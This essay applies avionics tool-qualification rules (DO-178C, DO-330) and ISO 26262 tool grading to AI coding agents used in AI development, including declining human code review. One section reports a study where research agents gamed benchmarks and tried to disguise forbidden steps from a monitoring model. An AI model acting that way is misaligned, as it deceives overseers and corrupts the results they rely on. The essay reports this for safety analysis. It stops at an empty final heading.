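# Avionics tool qualification (DO-178C and DO-330) as a precedent for AI systems that build AI

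## How airborne software is certified

Tool qualification is the process by which makers of aircraft software show that they can trust a software tool for a stated use without checking its output. The rules are in two documents from 2011. DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the main standard for software that flies on civil aircraft, and one of its sections sets out when a tool needs qualification and how demanding that qualification must be. DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, contains the procedure. Its text is adapted from DO-178C, so most of the ideas in tool qualification come from the way authorities accept airborne software.

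RTCA, a standards body in the United States, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, jointly wrote DO-178C and DO-330. EUROCAE publishes the same content as ED-12C and ED-215 respectively. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning in DO-178C, quotes the standard's stated purpose, which is to guide the production of software that performs its intended function "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets the airworthiness requirements. Compliance produces evidence about how a team built and checked the program, but no figure for how often the program will fail. An authority bases its decision on that evidence.

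### Legal standing

The airworthiness regulations are law, but DO-178C is not. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually cited as Advisory Circular 20-115D, recognises DO-178C and DO-330 as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with those regulations. A manufacturer that chooses this means must follow the circular in all applicable respects.

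The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which the two agencies harmonised as far as they could. It adds that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the product in question. A company that doesn't use DO-178C must therefore prove equivalence, which helps explain how a voluntary document can work much like a rule.

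The FAA still lists the circular as active, and none of the drafts in its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, with comment deadlines in December 2026, would replace it. However, a status report by the FAA (2025) listed a "potential" revision, 20-115E, in connection with RTCA's work on commercial and open-source software.

### Software levels

The amount of evidence a team must produce depends on the harm its software could do. Engineers first conduct a system safety assessment to work out how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The worst of those outcomes determines the software level, from A to E, often called the "design assurance level". The effects in the table below follow the definitions in Pothon (2012), *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*.

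| Level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Example function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire flight control |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to do its work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Collision avoidance on a drone |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | Voice radio |
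| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload, such as a routine change of flight plan | Flight-planning aid |
| E | No safety effect | No effect on safety, on the aircraft's operation or on crew workload | Passenger entertainment |

The Level B example comes from a project described below, and the Level E example comes from *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). The other three are illustrations. Each aircraft's safety assessment determines the actual levels, so the same kind of function can have different levels in different designs.

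The level determines how many results the team has to show and how independent the people who check the work must be from those who did it. At Level E, DO-178C requires nothing. At Level D, the team does not have to submit its source code as evidence. Pothon attributes this to a wish to make purchased components easier to use, since their vendors often don't share the source code. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, sometimes adds instructions that don't correspond to any line of source code. At Level A, the team must verify these instructions as well.

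### One requirement, from system to object code

DO-178C states its demands as objectives. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that an objective in the standard is something a developer must meet to show compliance, while an activity is a task for meeting it. For example, one objective is that source code conforms to the project's coding standard, and reading the code line by line is an activity that could satisfy it. Developers may substitute their own activities if they can show that the objective is still met, which lets a tool take over work that a person used to do.

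Most of the objectives concern verification, which consists of the reviews, analyses and tests that show an output is correct. They follow the order in which software is developed. According to *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), a team turns system requirements into high-level software requirements, those into low-level requirements and an architecture, those into source code, and the source code into executable object code, which runs on the aircraft's computer. Some objectives apply to each output on its own, and others to whether it agrees with the input the team produced it from.

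A Canadian project provides an example of this chain. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to Level B that detects other aircraft near a drone, determines which of them threaten a collision and commands a manoeuvre. One requirement is that the drone must move out of the way when the system has identified a threat.

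The team broke the system requirements down into high-level software requirements and linked each one to its source. These links, which the standard calls trace data, let a reviewer confirm that nothing was left out or added by mistake. The team then wrote the high-level requirements in Alloy, a formal language whose analysis program searches for situations that break a stated rule. The search found that a threat could exist without triggering a manoeuvre, because one requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should start and another did not rank manoeuvres when several threats appeared together. The team rewrote both requirements, added two more to define the conditions, and ran the search again without finding a counterexample. Alloy checks only small cases, here up to a size of five, so the result supports the requirements but does not prove them correct.

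Someone who had not drafted the requirements then reviewed all 16 against a checklist of objectives, including agreement with the system requirements, accuracy, consistency and verifiability. Any fault went back to the original author as a recorded defect. DO-178C uses the term "independence" for this separation between the person who produces an item and the person who verifies it, and requires it for more objectives as the level rises.

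In the design stage, engineers then write low-level requirements that describe how the software will meet the high-level ones. The project used a commercial code generator to produce source code from design models, then used analysis tools to check the code against coding standards. Zrelli and colleagues did not fully carry out the last stage, integration, so the description here follows the standard. The team compiles the code, loads it into the target computer and tests it there. They base the tests on the requirements, because tests written to match the code would tend to confirm whatever the code already does. For the drone, a tester would input data for a converging aircraft and check for the manoeuvre command, then try abnormal inputs such as a track that vanishes halfway.

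Further objectives concern the tests themselves. The team must show that its test procedures are correct and that the tests cover every requirement. From Level C upwards, it must also show that the tests have exercised the code's structure, to a degree that depends on the level. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the code may not trace to any requirement, in which case the team should normally remove it.

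All this evidence goes towards certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that an activity or a qualified tool satisfies an objective. Credit is narrow in scope. In an example from Pothon (2013), *DO-330/ED-215*, the credit for a program that checks source code against a coding standard covers only the objective about conformity to that standard. The team needs separate evidence for the objective that the drone turns away from the other aircraft.

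### Successive checks

According to Pothon, one of the standard's main principles is to require "multiple verification filters". No single check has to be perfect, because each should catch some of what the previous one missed. In the drone project, a formal analysis found the missing manoeuvre. If it hadn't, the independent reviewer might have noticed the vague wording, an engineer writing the low-level requirements might have asked when the manoeuvre was supposed to begin, or a test of the finished program might have shown that it didn't respond to a threat.

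Most of the checks in DO-178C compare an output with the thing it came from, starting with the system requirements. If those requirements specify the wrong behaviour, a program can satisfy every later check and still be dangerous. The standard leaves it to the system engineers to decide whether the requirements are right, and Holloway and Graydon list its reliance on system requirements, and on a separate safety process, among their main observations. They also found it difficult to discern why the evidence for a given objective should justify the conclusion drawn from it. The standard is much more explicit about what a team must show than about why showing it is enough, so anyone applying the scheme outside aviation has to supply part of that reasoning.

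### Tools, from DO-178B to DO-330

The drone project depended on software tools at nearly every step: the Alloy analyser, the code generator, and the programs that ran the tests and measured their coverage. Aviation defines "tool" broadly. The definition in *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification*, a textbook chapter, begins with any computer program, or functional part of one, that helps to "develop, transform, test, analyze" other software. Although these tools don't run on the aircraft, a faulty code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, and a faulty test program can fail to catch one.

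The standard covered tools before 2011, but in less detail. RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, revised it in 1985, and rewrote it completely in December 1992 as DO-178B, which introduced the present five levels and the tables of objectives. DO-178B defined two classes of tool that needed qualification. "Development tools" could insert errors into airborne software when their output was not verified, and they had to meet the same objectives as that software. "Verification tools" could only fail to detect errors, so it was enough to show that they did what their users required under normal operating conditions.

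Pothon (2012) records two complaints about this scheme. The names suggested that the kind of tool was what mattered, and they could mislead people about what a tool did. The objectives for airborne software also fitted development tools badly. For example, an aircraft may lose a function if a program runs out of memory in flight, but an engineer can simply restart a code generator that runs out of memory on a workstation.

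RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in December 2004 to revise DO-178B. The committee was told to keep the approach based on objectives that didn't depend on any particular technology, and its members wanted to do this "without raising the bar". It finished in November 2011, having produced seven documents. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), section 12.2 of DO-178C replaced the two old names for types of tool with three criteria based on how a project uses a tool, and five tool qualification levels. DO-330 contains the objectives for each level.

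According to Pothon (2013), the committee made DO-330 a separate document because it wanted to encourage automation and saw no reason to limit tool assurance to aircraft. Tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, but the committee wanted assurance that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced. Because DO-330 is independent of any domain, a vendor could qualify a tool by one process and sell it to makers of spacecraft, cars or medical equipment. An industry that adopts DO-330 still has to declare that it applies, write its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and decide which qualification level each use requires.

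AI developers have not written such criteria, but they have begun to need an answer to the question the criteria address. AI systems now write and test much of the code that developers use to build later AI systems. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human direction, fits the aviation definition of a tool, which is a program that helps to develop and test other software. The agent may help to build a successor model, a later AI model whose code, data, training or tests came partly from an earlier one. An avionics engineer would consider the agent an ordinary unqualified tool if people still check everything it produces. Once they stop checking, the engineer would ask what evidence has replaced the check and how much harm an undetected error could do.

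## When a software tool must be qualified

Under section 12.2.1 of DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process required by the standard, without verifying the tool's output as section 6 describes.

A team eliminates source code review, for example, if it stops reviewing code because it trusts the program that generated it. The team reduces the review if it checks only part of the code for the same reason, and automates it if another program does the review. In each case, the project loses some human work that might have caught an error, so qualification is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaced.

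### Verification and approval

In section 6, verifying an output means evaluating it against the inputs and standards that governed its production. A review relies on a person's judgement, while an analysis gives evidence that someone else can reproduce, such as a calculation of a program's longest possible running time. The team records what it examined and found in every review, analysis and test.

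Approval in ordinary software development requires much less. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague clicks a button to let it into the shared code. The click looks the same whether the colleague compared every line with a specification or read only the title, so an approval is not evidence that the change was verified.

### Four ordinary tools

Engineers rely on a text editor to save source code as they typed it, but the editor needs no qualification. It takes over none of the required processes, and if it dropped a character, the error would be in the source code, which the team reviews and tests anyway.

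A compiler automates a required step, the production of object code, and it can mistranslate correct source code. But the team then tests the object code against requirements that do not come from the compiler. DO-178C accepts a compiler for a given product once the team has successfully verified that product. A team that cut back its tests because the compiler had a good reputation would lose this exemption from qualification.

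A code generator needs qualification if nobody reviews the code it produces, but not if the team reviews that code as though a person had written it. Two projects can therefore use the same generator and only one of them has to qualify it. According to Pothon, a qualified generator can earn credit for the objectives that a source code review would otherwise satisfy, including compliance with the low-level requirements and the coding standard. The team must still confirm that the generator processed every input file, and it can determine memory use and worst-case running time only once the code exists. The credit does not cover whether the design model is correct, since the generator only translates it.

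A coverage analyser records which parts of the code ran during the tests. It can't put an error into the aircraft's software, but if it marks an untested branch as tested, the team won't write the missing test. Measuring coverage is the step meant to find such gaps, and no later step has that purpose. Teams rarely repeat the measurement by hand, so the analyser needs qualification.

### Language models as drafting tools in aviation

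In accounts published in 2025 and 2026, aviation engineers apply the same rule to language models. The model may draft requirements, code or tests, but people verify the drafts, and the team claims no certification credit for the model.

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a presentation by a company that sells AI software for this work, gives two conditions for using a language model as an unqualified tool. The team must be able to trace everything the model generated and must track whether someone has reviewed it. Otherwise the DO-330 qualification levels apply, which Seres considers "currently not feasible" for language models.

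Seres also gives an example of a fault that a careless reviewer could miss. An engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calls the function, calls it again to get the "expected" answer, and compares the two, so it passes even if the function is wrong. A reviewer working to the DO-178C objective that test procedures are correct should notice the fault. A team that accepted the test because it passed would have used an unqualified tool to eliminate a required process.

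In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) took a similar position at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, sees value in using AI to write requirements for existing code or to generate tests from plain-language descriptions. Partly because a model's results are probabilistic, Charrier concludes that people must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

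Large manufacturers have adopted such tools too. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes Code Assistant, one of the company's more than 70 generative AI applications, and a software engineer who uses it to produce in moments what once took days. Boeing lists human oversight among its principles for AI. The article is evidence that engineers use the tool, but it doesn't show how they verify its drafts. It also doesn't mention certification credit or whether Code Assistant contributes to software that flies.

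In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA wrote that an AI tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs (EASA, 2026). If they rely on an output in safety-related work without this verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is stricter than DO-178C in one respect, because DO-178C requires independent verification only for some objectives and software levels. The paper has no legal force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same month that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, and that a second proposal would adapt them to individual areas of aviation.

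All of this depends on people verifying the drafts. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how autonomously the model works, how much impact it has and how observable its output is. They identify both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection as risks, and say that without suitable safeguards the models are a significant source of development risk.

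Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, described in *Generation and Verification*. Developers can run the verification tool themselves on any code, whether or not the AI agent decides to, because the researchers reasoned that a model is badly placed to judge whether its own code needs checking. In a two-week pilot, the nine developers used verification more than any other function.

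### How AI developers use AI

AI companies now produce most of their code in this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

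More code does not mean proportionally more progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises an August report in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The eightfold rise in code matters here because someone or something has to check it all.

AI also does work other than coding. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development. The company defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to understand the result to approve it, and they argue that such approval is meaningless.

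Staff at these companies describe reading less of what AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, and a colleague known online as roon, who describes having to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that Anthropic had reached a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only in exceptional cases. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if staff can't keep up with Claude. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full and aligned self-improvement safely.

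These are remarks by individuals and general statements by companies. Google's published figure covers AI-generated code that engineers have approved, but it does not show how closely they read it. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI-written work.

Public code provides a partial substitute. The same team compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026, in more than 2,000 open-source repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, although weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate fell below 30%.

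The depth of review fell more widely. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for all changes on AI-assisted changes, and to 46% of that rate on other changes. A reviewer can read carefully without commenting, so the decline suggests less attention but doesn't prove it.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the internal records of a mid-sized business software company. The company does not develop AI, but its engineers used the same kind of coding agents, with no spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

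They compared the change in each developer's monthly output after first using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplies output by 1.46. The company's raw average slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

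The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Start of the period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
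| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with comments. By the end, about a third of changes had no human review, about half were approved without comment, and roughly a fifth had a written human assessment. Even a comment doesn't show that the reviewer checked the code against a requirement. The cause was a shortage of time more than leniency towards AI, since reviewers were no less likely to look at a change labelled as AI-written than at another change by the same author.

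The measurable quality of the code did not drop. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors did not follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues note that these measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. An aviation authority would also want to know what the missing reviews would have found, which can't be inferred from a low reversal rate if fewer people are checking the code.

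### Research in which AI approves the code

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave most of a research process to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The study involved Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Teams of five agents worked on one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and assembled the data. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

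A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On some of them another language model graded the answers. For each benchmark the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The evaluator combined these shares into a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one other benchmark from them entirely.

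No person had to approve the agents' code. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each program and checked that it used no benchmark data and copied no behaviour from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. If an agent edited the code after approval, it had to apply again.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea for each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

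A later scan of 1,601 attempts, in which Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspicious cases, found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten it imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewing model. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None became a reported result. The 2.4% rate includes only cheating that the scan could recognise.

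A further experiment was a small case of one model helping to build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

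### Applying the rule to AI developers

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it takes over a required process and nobody verifies its output as section 6 of the standard specifies. AI developers don't verify much of what their agents produce, at least not in that sense, so by the same rule those agents would need qualification. This argument is an inference from the text of DO-178C, and no published author appears to have made it in this form.

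The rule refers to processes "of this document", but AI developers have no such document. Nothing obliges them to trace code to a requirement or to review it against a list of objectives, so on a literal reading the rule never applies to them. A reasonable substitute for those processes is any check that a developer relies on when it claims that a model is safe to train, use or release. Human code review can be one such check. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers who design safeguards against misbehaving AI have included human review of AI-written code. A company that relies on this safeguard but whose staff have stopped reading the code meets the first condition.

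The rule also has to exempt harmless work. DO-178C has no requirements for Level E software, and an agent that makes a chart for an internal meeting shouldn't need qualification either. AI developers would have to decide which outputs could cause serious harm before they could make much use of the rule.

Anthropic's evidence on automated code review is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a weaker reason to remove the human one. According to The Decoder, the company says that Claude's code is now roughly as good as its engineers' code. It also looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai service, and estimated that an automated reviewer running on Claude would have stopped about a third of them before release. A defender of current practice could accept the rule and cite these claims to argue that AI already matches the process it replaces. But the estimate covers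 only bugs that had already got past the existing checks. To show that the automated reviewer gives equal confidence, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the bugs that people catch it would miss.

It is plausible that much AI output goes unverified, but the share has been poorly measured. The best figures come from a company that doesn't develop frontier models and from public repositories, while the evidence from inside AI companies consists mostly of remarks by staff. Bodkin and colleagues propose investigating this by having independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company.

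A stronger argument against requiring qualification is that AI developers test their code. Aviation accepts an unqualified compiler because the team tests the compiler's output, and the same reasoning covers some uses of AI. Suppose an agent rewrites a numerical routine to run faster, and engineers compare the new routine with the old one on a wide range of inputs that they chose themselves. The comparison verifies that the results match, so the agent needs no qualification for that purpose.

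The comparison with a compiler fails when the agent does more than a compiler does. A compiler starts from source code that people have reviewed, and it has no part in writing the tests. A coding agent often works from a short request, decides what the code should do and then writes the tests too, so it can produce the kind of empty test that Seres describes. Tests also support only the objectives they address. They can show that a program gives the right answers on the inputs tried, but not that it contains only what its specification calls for.

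Developers can also cite the evaluations they run on a finished model as evidence. In Chen and colleagues' work, the hidden benchmark directly tests the claim that a method reduces deception on that benchmark, so nobody needs to trust the agent to accept the result. But it doesn't check what else the agent's code might have done. Chen and colleagues say that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that unknown or rare failures may have no benchmark. Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw which reaches a trained model may be undetectable, and expensive to remove because the developer would have to retrain the model.

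Whether an agent needs qualification therefore depends on how its developer uses it. The table assumes that an undetected error could do serious harm.

| Use of the AI system | What the developer relies on | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts code that an engineer checks against a written specification | The engineer's recorded check | No |
| Speeds up a routine that engineers then test against the old version | The engineers' tests | No, if the tests cover the inputs that matter |
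| Writes training code that a colleague approves without comment | The agent, unless records show a real check | Probably |
| Writes both a program and the only tests of it | The agent | Yes |
| Approves another agent's code in place of a person | The approving model | Yes |

A developer can avoid qualifying an agent by having people verify the agent's work again. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning each one. At that scale, the developer would have to give up much of the speed it gained by using agents, or have people check only the methods it intends to use.

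## How the required qualification level is set

DO-178C sets a tool's qualification level (TQL) according to the level of the aircraft's software, from A to E, and what an error in the tool could do to that software. TQLs range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

### The three criteria

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives the wording of the three classes into which DO-178C sorts the uses of tools. In substance they are:

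- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other process. That other process may be a different verification step, or a development step that could affect the airborne software.
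- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use, and Criterion 2 does not apply.

The software level then determines the TQL. The FAA's circular on airborne software lists the same levels.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

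Level E has no column because DO-178C sets no requirements for that level. At TQL-5, the tool's user can supply all the evidence. TQL-1 through TQL-4 also require evidence of how the developer built and checked the tool.

The usual Criterion 1 tool is a code generator. Pothon describes code generators, and similar programs that generate configuration files or other data the software reads, as the main and perhaps the only examples. The steep scale for these tools makes sense, because a generator's fault can go straight into the product, while a checker's fault does harm only if the product also contains an error that the checker misses.

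Many faults in a code generator are harmless. If the generator crashes, it produces no software to install on the aircraft. If it writes code that breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects the code. A wrong comment or an unused variable does not change the program's behaviour. Pothon concludes that a generator's error affects safety only when the output fails to comply with the input and no later step detects the error.

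### One analyser under two criteria

Criterion 2 is the hardest of the three to recognise because it depends on what other work the team stops doing. Suppose a Level A project uses a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it, to find calculations that could overflow, producing a result too large for the space set aside to hold it. Engineers used to look for these by hand during code review, and now they rely on the analyser. The team claims credit only for the property that the analyser checks, so Criterion 3 applies rather than Criterion 2, and the tool needs TQL-5.

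The same project also runs tests that feed extreme values into the program to provoke an overflow. The team later proposes to drop these tests because the analyser reports that no overflow is possible. That puts the analyser under Criterion 2, so it now needs TQL-4. The result would be the same if engineers used the report to justify leaving out code that guards against overflow, because they would be cutting back a development step.

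The same analyser can fall under Criterion 2 or Criterion 3, and Pothon notes that only the certification credit separates them. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, quotes the reason for the distinction, which is that problems arise when a team trusts one verification activity and claims relief from others "that are not the direct purpose of that verification activity". If the team drops tests because it trusts the analyser, it loses a chance to catch an overflow that the analyser missed.

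A team that can't get enough evidence from the vendor for TQL-4 can keep the analyser at TQL-5 and keep running the tests. It can also move gradually from one criterion to the other. Pothon describes a team that qualifies a tool at TQL-5 and records how it performs in service. If the record shows that a later check has never found an error, the team may propose to drop that check and raise the tool to TQL-4, using the record as part of the evidence. An AI developer that drops human review because an AI reviewer has performed well makes the same inference, but in aviation the developer would be expected to provide the record.

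DO-178B classed both uses as "verification tools", so the FAA tells manufacturers to requalify an old verification tool if its present use requires TQL-4. If TQL-5 is enough, they can keep using the old process.

Practitioners still disagree about which criterion applies to some tools. At Level A, a team must measure modified condition/decision coverage, which shows whether the tests made each condition in a decision independently affect the outcome. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) puts tools that measure this coverage under Criterion 2, so they need TQL-4. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* puts the company's own test suite, which measures coverage, under Criterion 3. Rapita Systems, another vendor, says verification tools typically fall under Criterion 3.

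The vendors have an interest in the lower grade, but their reading fits the wording better. A team can use a coverage report to claim credit for the coverage objective, but not to skip any other check. Rapita Systems gives a clearer example of Criterion 2: a team tests its design model and, because its code generator is qualified, does less checking of the generated code. The tool that tests the model then replaces some of the checks on the code.

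### How the car industry grades tools

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, also grades the use of a tool, but it gives more weight to the chance that something else will catch the tool's mistakes. In the method described in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, an analyst asks of each use whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected. The tool impact is TI1 if neither is possible and TI2 otherwise.

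For a TI2 use, the analyst lists the ways the tool might fail and looks for measures that would prevent or detect each one. The tool error detection rating is TD1 if confidence in those measures is high, TD2 if it is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. The TI and TD ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as set out in Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*.

| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification needed? |
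|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

In an example from Wildmoser and colleagues, a team uses the program Zip to pack the files of a release into an archive. Zip might corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. The team unpacks the archive and uses another program, Diff, to compare the contents with the originals. If the team has high confidence in that comparison, it can rate the detection of corrupted contents at TD1. Zip might also corrupt the files' properties, so the team also needs to compare the directory listings. To avoid overlooking such failures, the analyst can ask of each output whether there might be too much of it, too little, or the right amount with the wrong content.

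ISO 26262's table does not include the severity of a possible accident. The standard grades severity separately, by an automotive safety integrity level, and according to Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, this grade affects which qualification methods are suitable. In aviation, severity helps determine the tool qualification level (TQL) itself. Aviation also separates tools that can insert errors from tools that can only miss them, while ISO 26262 puts both in the same tool impact class, TI2.

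NuSMV is a model checker, a tool that explores the states a model of a system can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. Cofer lists it among the tools for checking the mode logic of an aircraft's flight guidance system, where one rule is that exactly one mode must be active. The check gives evidence that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. If the team claims credit only for that, NuSMV falls under Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every software level. If the team uses the result to drop tests at Level A or B, NuSMV needs TQL-4.

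Under ISO 26262, the same program is rated TI2 for impact because it could miss an unsafe state. If later tests would almost certainly expose any faults NuSMV missed, the team can claim TD1 and does not need to qualify it. If nothing else would expose them, the rating is TD3, which results in TCL3. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how a project qualified NuSMV for a driving system designed to keep working after a fault. The project treated the program as a black box, validated it with a set of test cases, and limited who could use it to reduce mistakes.

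So a model checker could need TQL-5 on an aircraft and no qualification on a car, even if both projects tested their software afterwards. However, Pothon reports that a supporting note in DO-330 allows a team to propose a lower TQL, taking into account how significant the credit is and how likely other activities are to find the same errors. The team has to work closely with the certification authority to agree on the lower level.

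The weakness of the car industry's method is that somebody has to estimate the chance of detecting a tool's errors. Siemens considers this rating subjective and thinks a tool vendor would find TD1 hard to justify. Reactive Systems was strict with its own product, Reactis. It rated the impact TI2 in every use and found at least one error rated TD3 in most uses, so it generally assigns Reactis TCL3.

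Siemens also warns against vendors' claims that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL, because the level classifies how the tool is used in a particular process. A project whose process differs even slightly from the one the vendor assessed can't rely on the vendor's result. The 2018 edition of these rules is still the published one but is being revised. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, records that a twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 14 October 2026.

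### Adopting DO-330 in another industry

An industry that prefers aviation's method can adopt DO-330 without DO-178C if its own standard declares DO-330 applicable and sets the criteria and the rule for assigning qualification levels. According to Pothon, that rule may include other considerations, such as how reliable the product must be, and the industry can adapt the terminology.

LDRA quotes a passage from DO-330 that lists cars, space systems, electronic hardware and aeronautical databases as possible areas of use. The worked example in DO-330's appendix reproduces the tool section of DO-278A, the standard for ground systems used in communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. DO-278A has its own assurance levels, and a Criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4 at the top two, AL1 and AL2, as it does for airborne software at Levels A and B.

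No equivalent exists for companies that train general-purpose AI models. The nearest text may be ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in cars. One clause covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the software tools used to develop AI models, including principles for training and evaluation. However, ISO says the specification gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods, so a car maker will find nothing specific there on an AI agent that writes the program used to train a neural network. ISO has marked the document for revision.

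### Five tools that help to build an AI model

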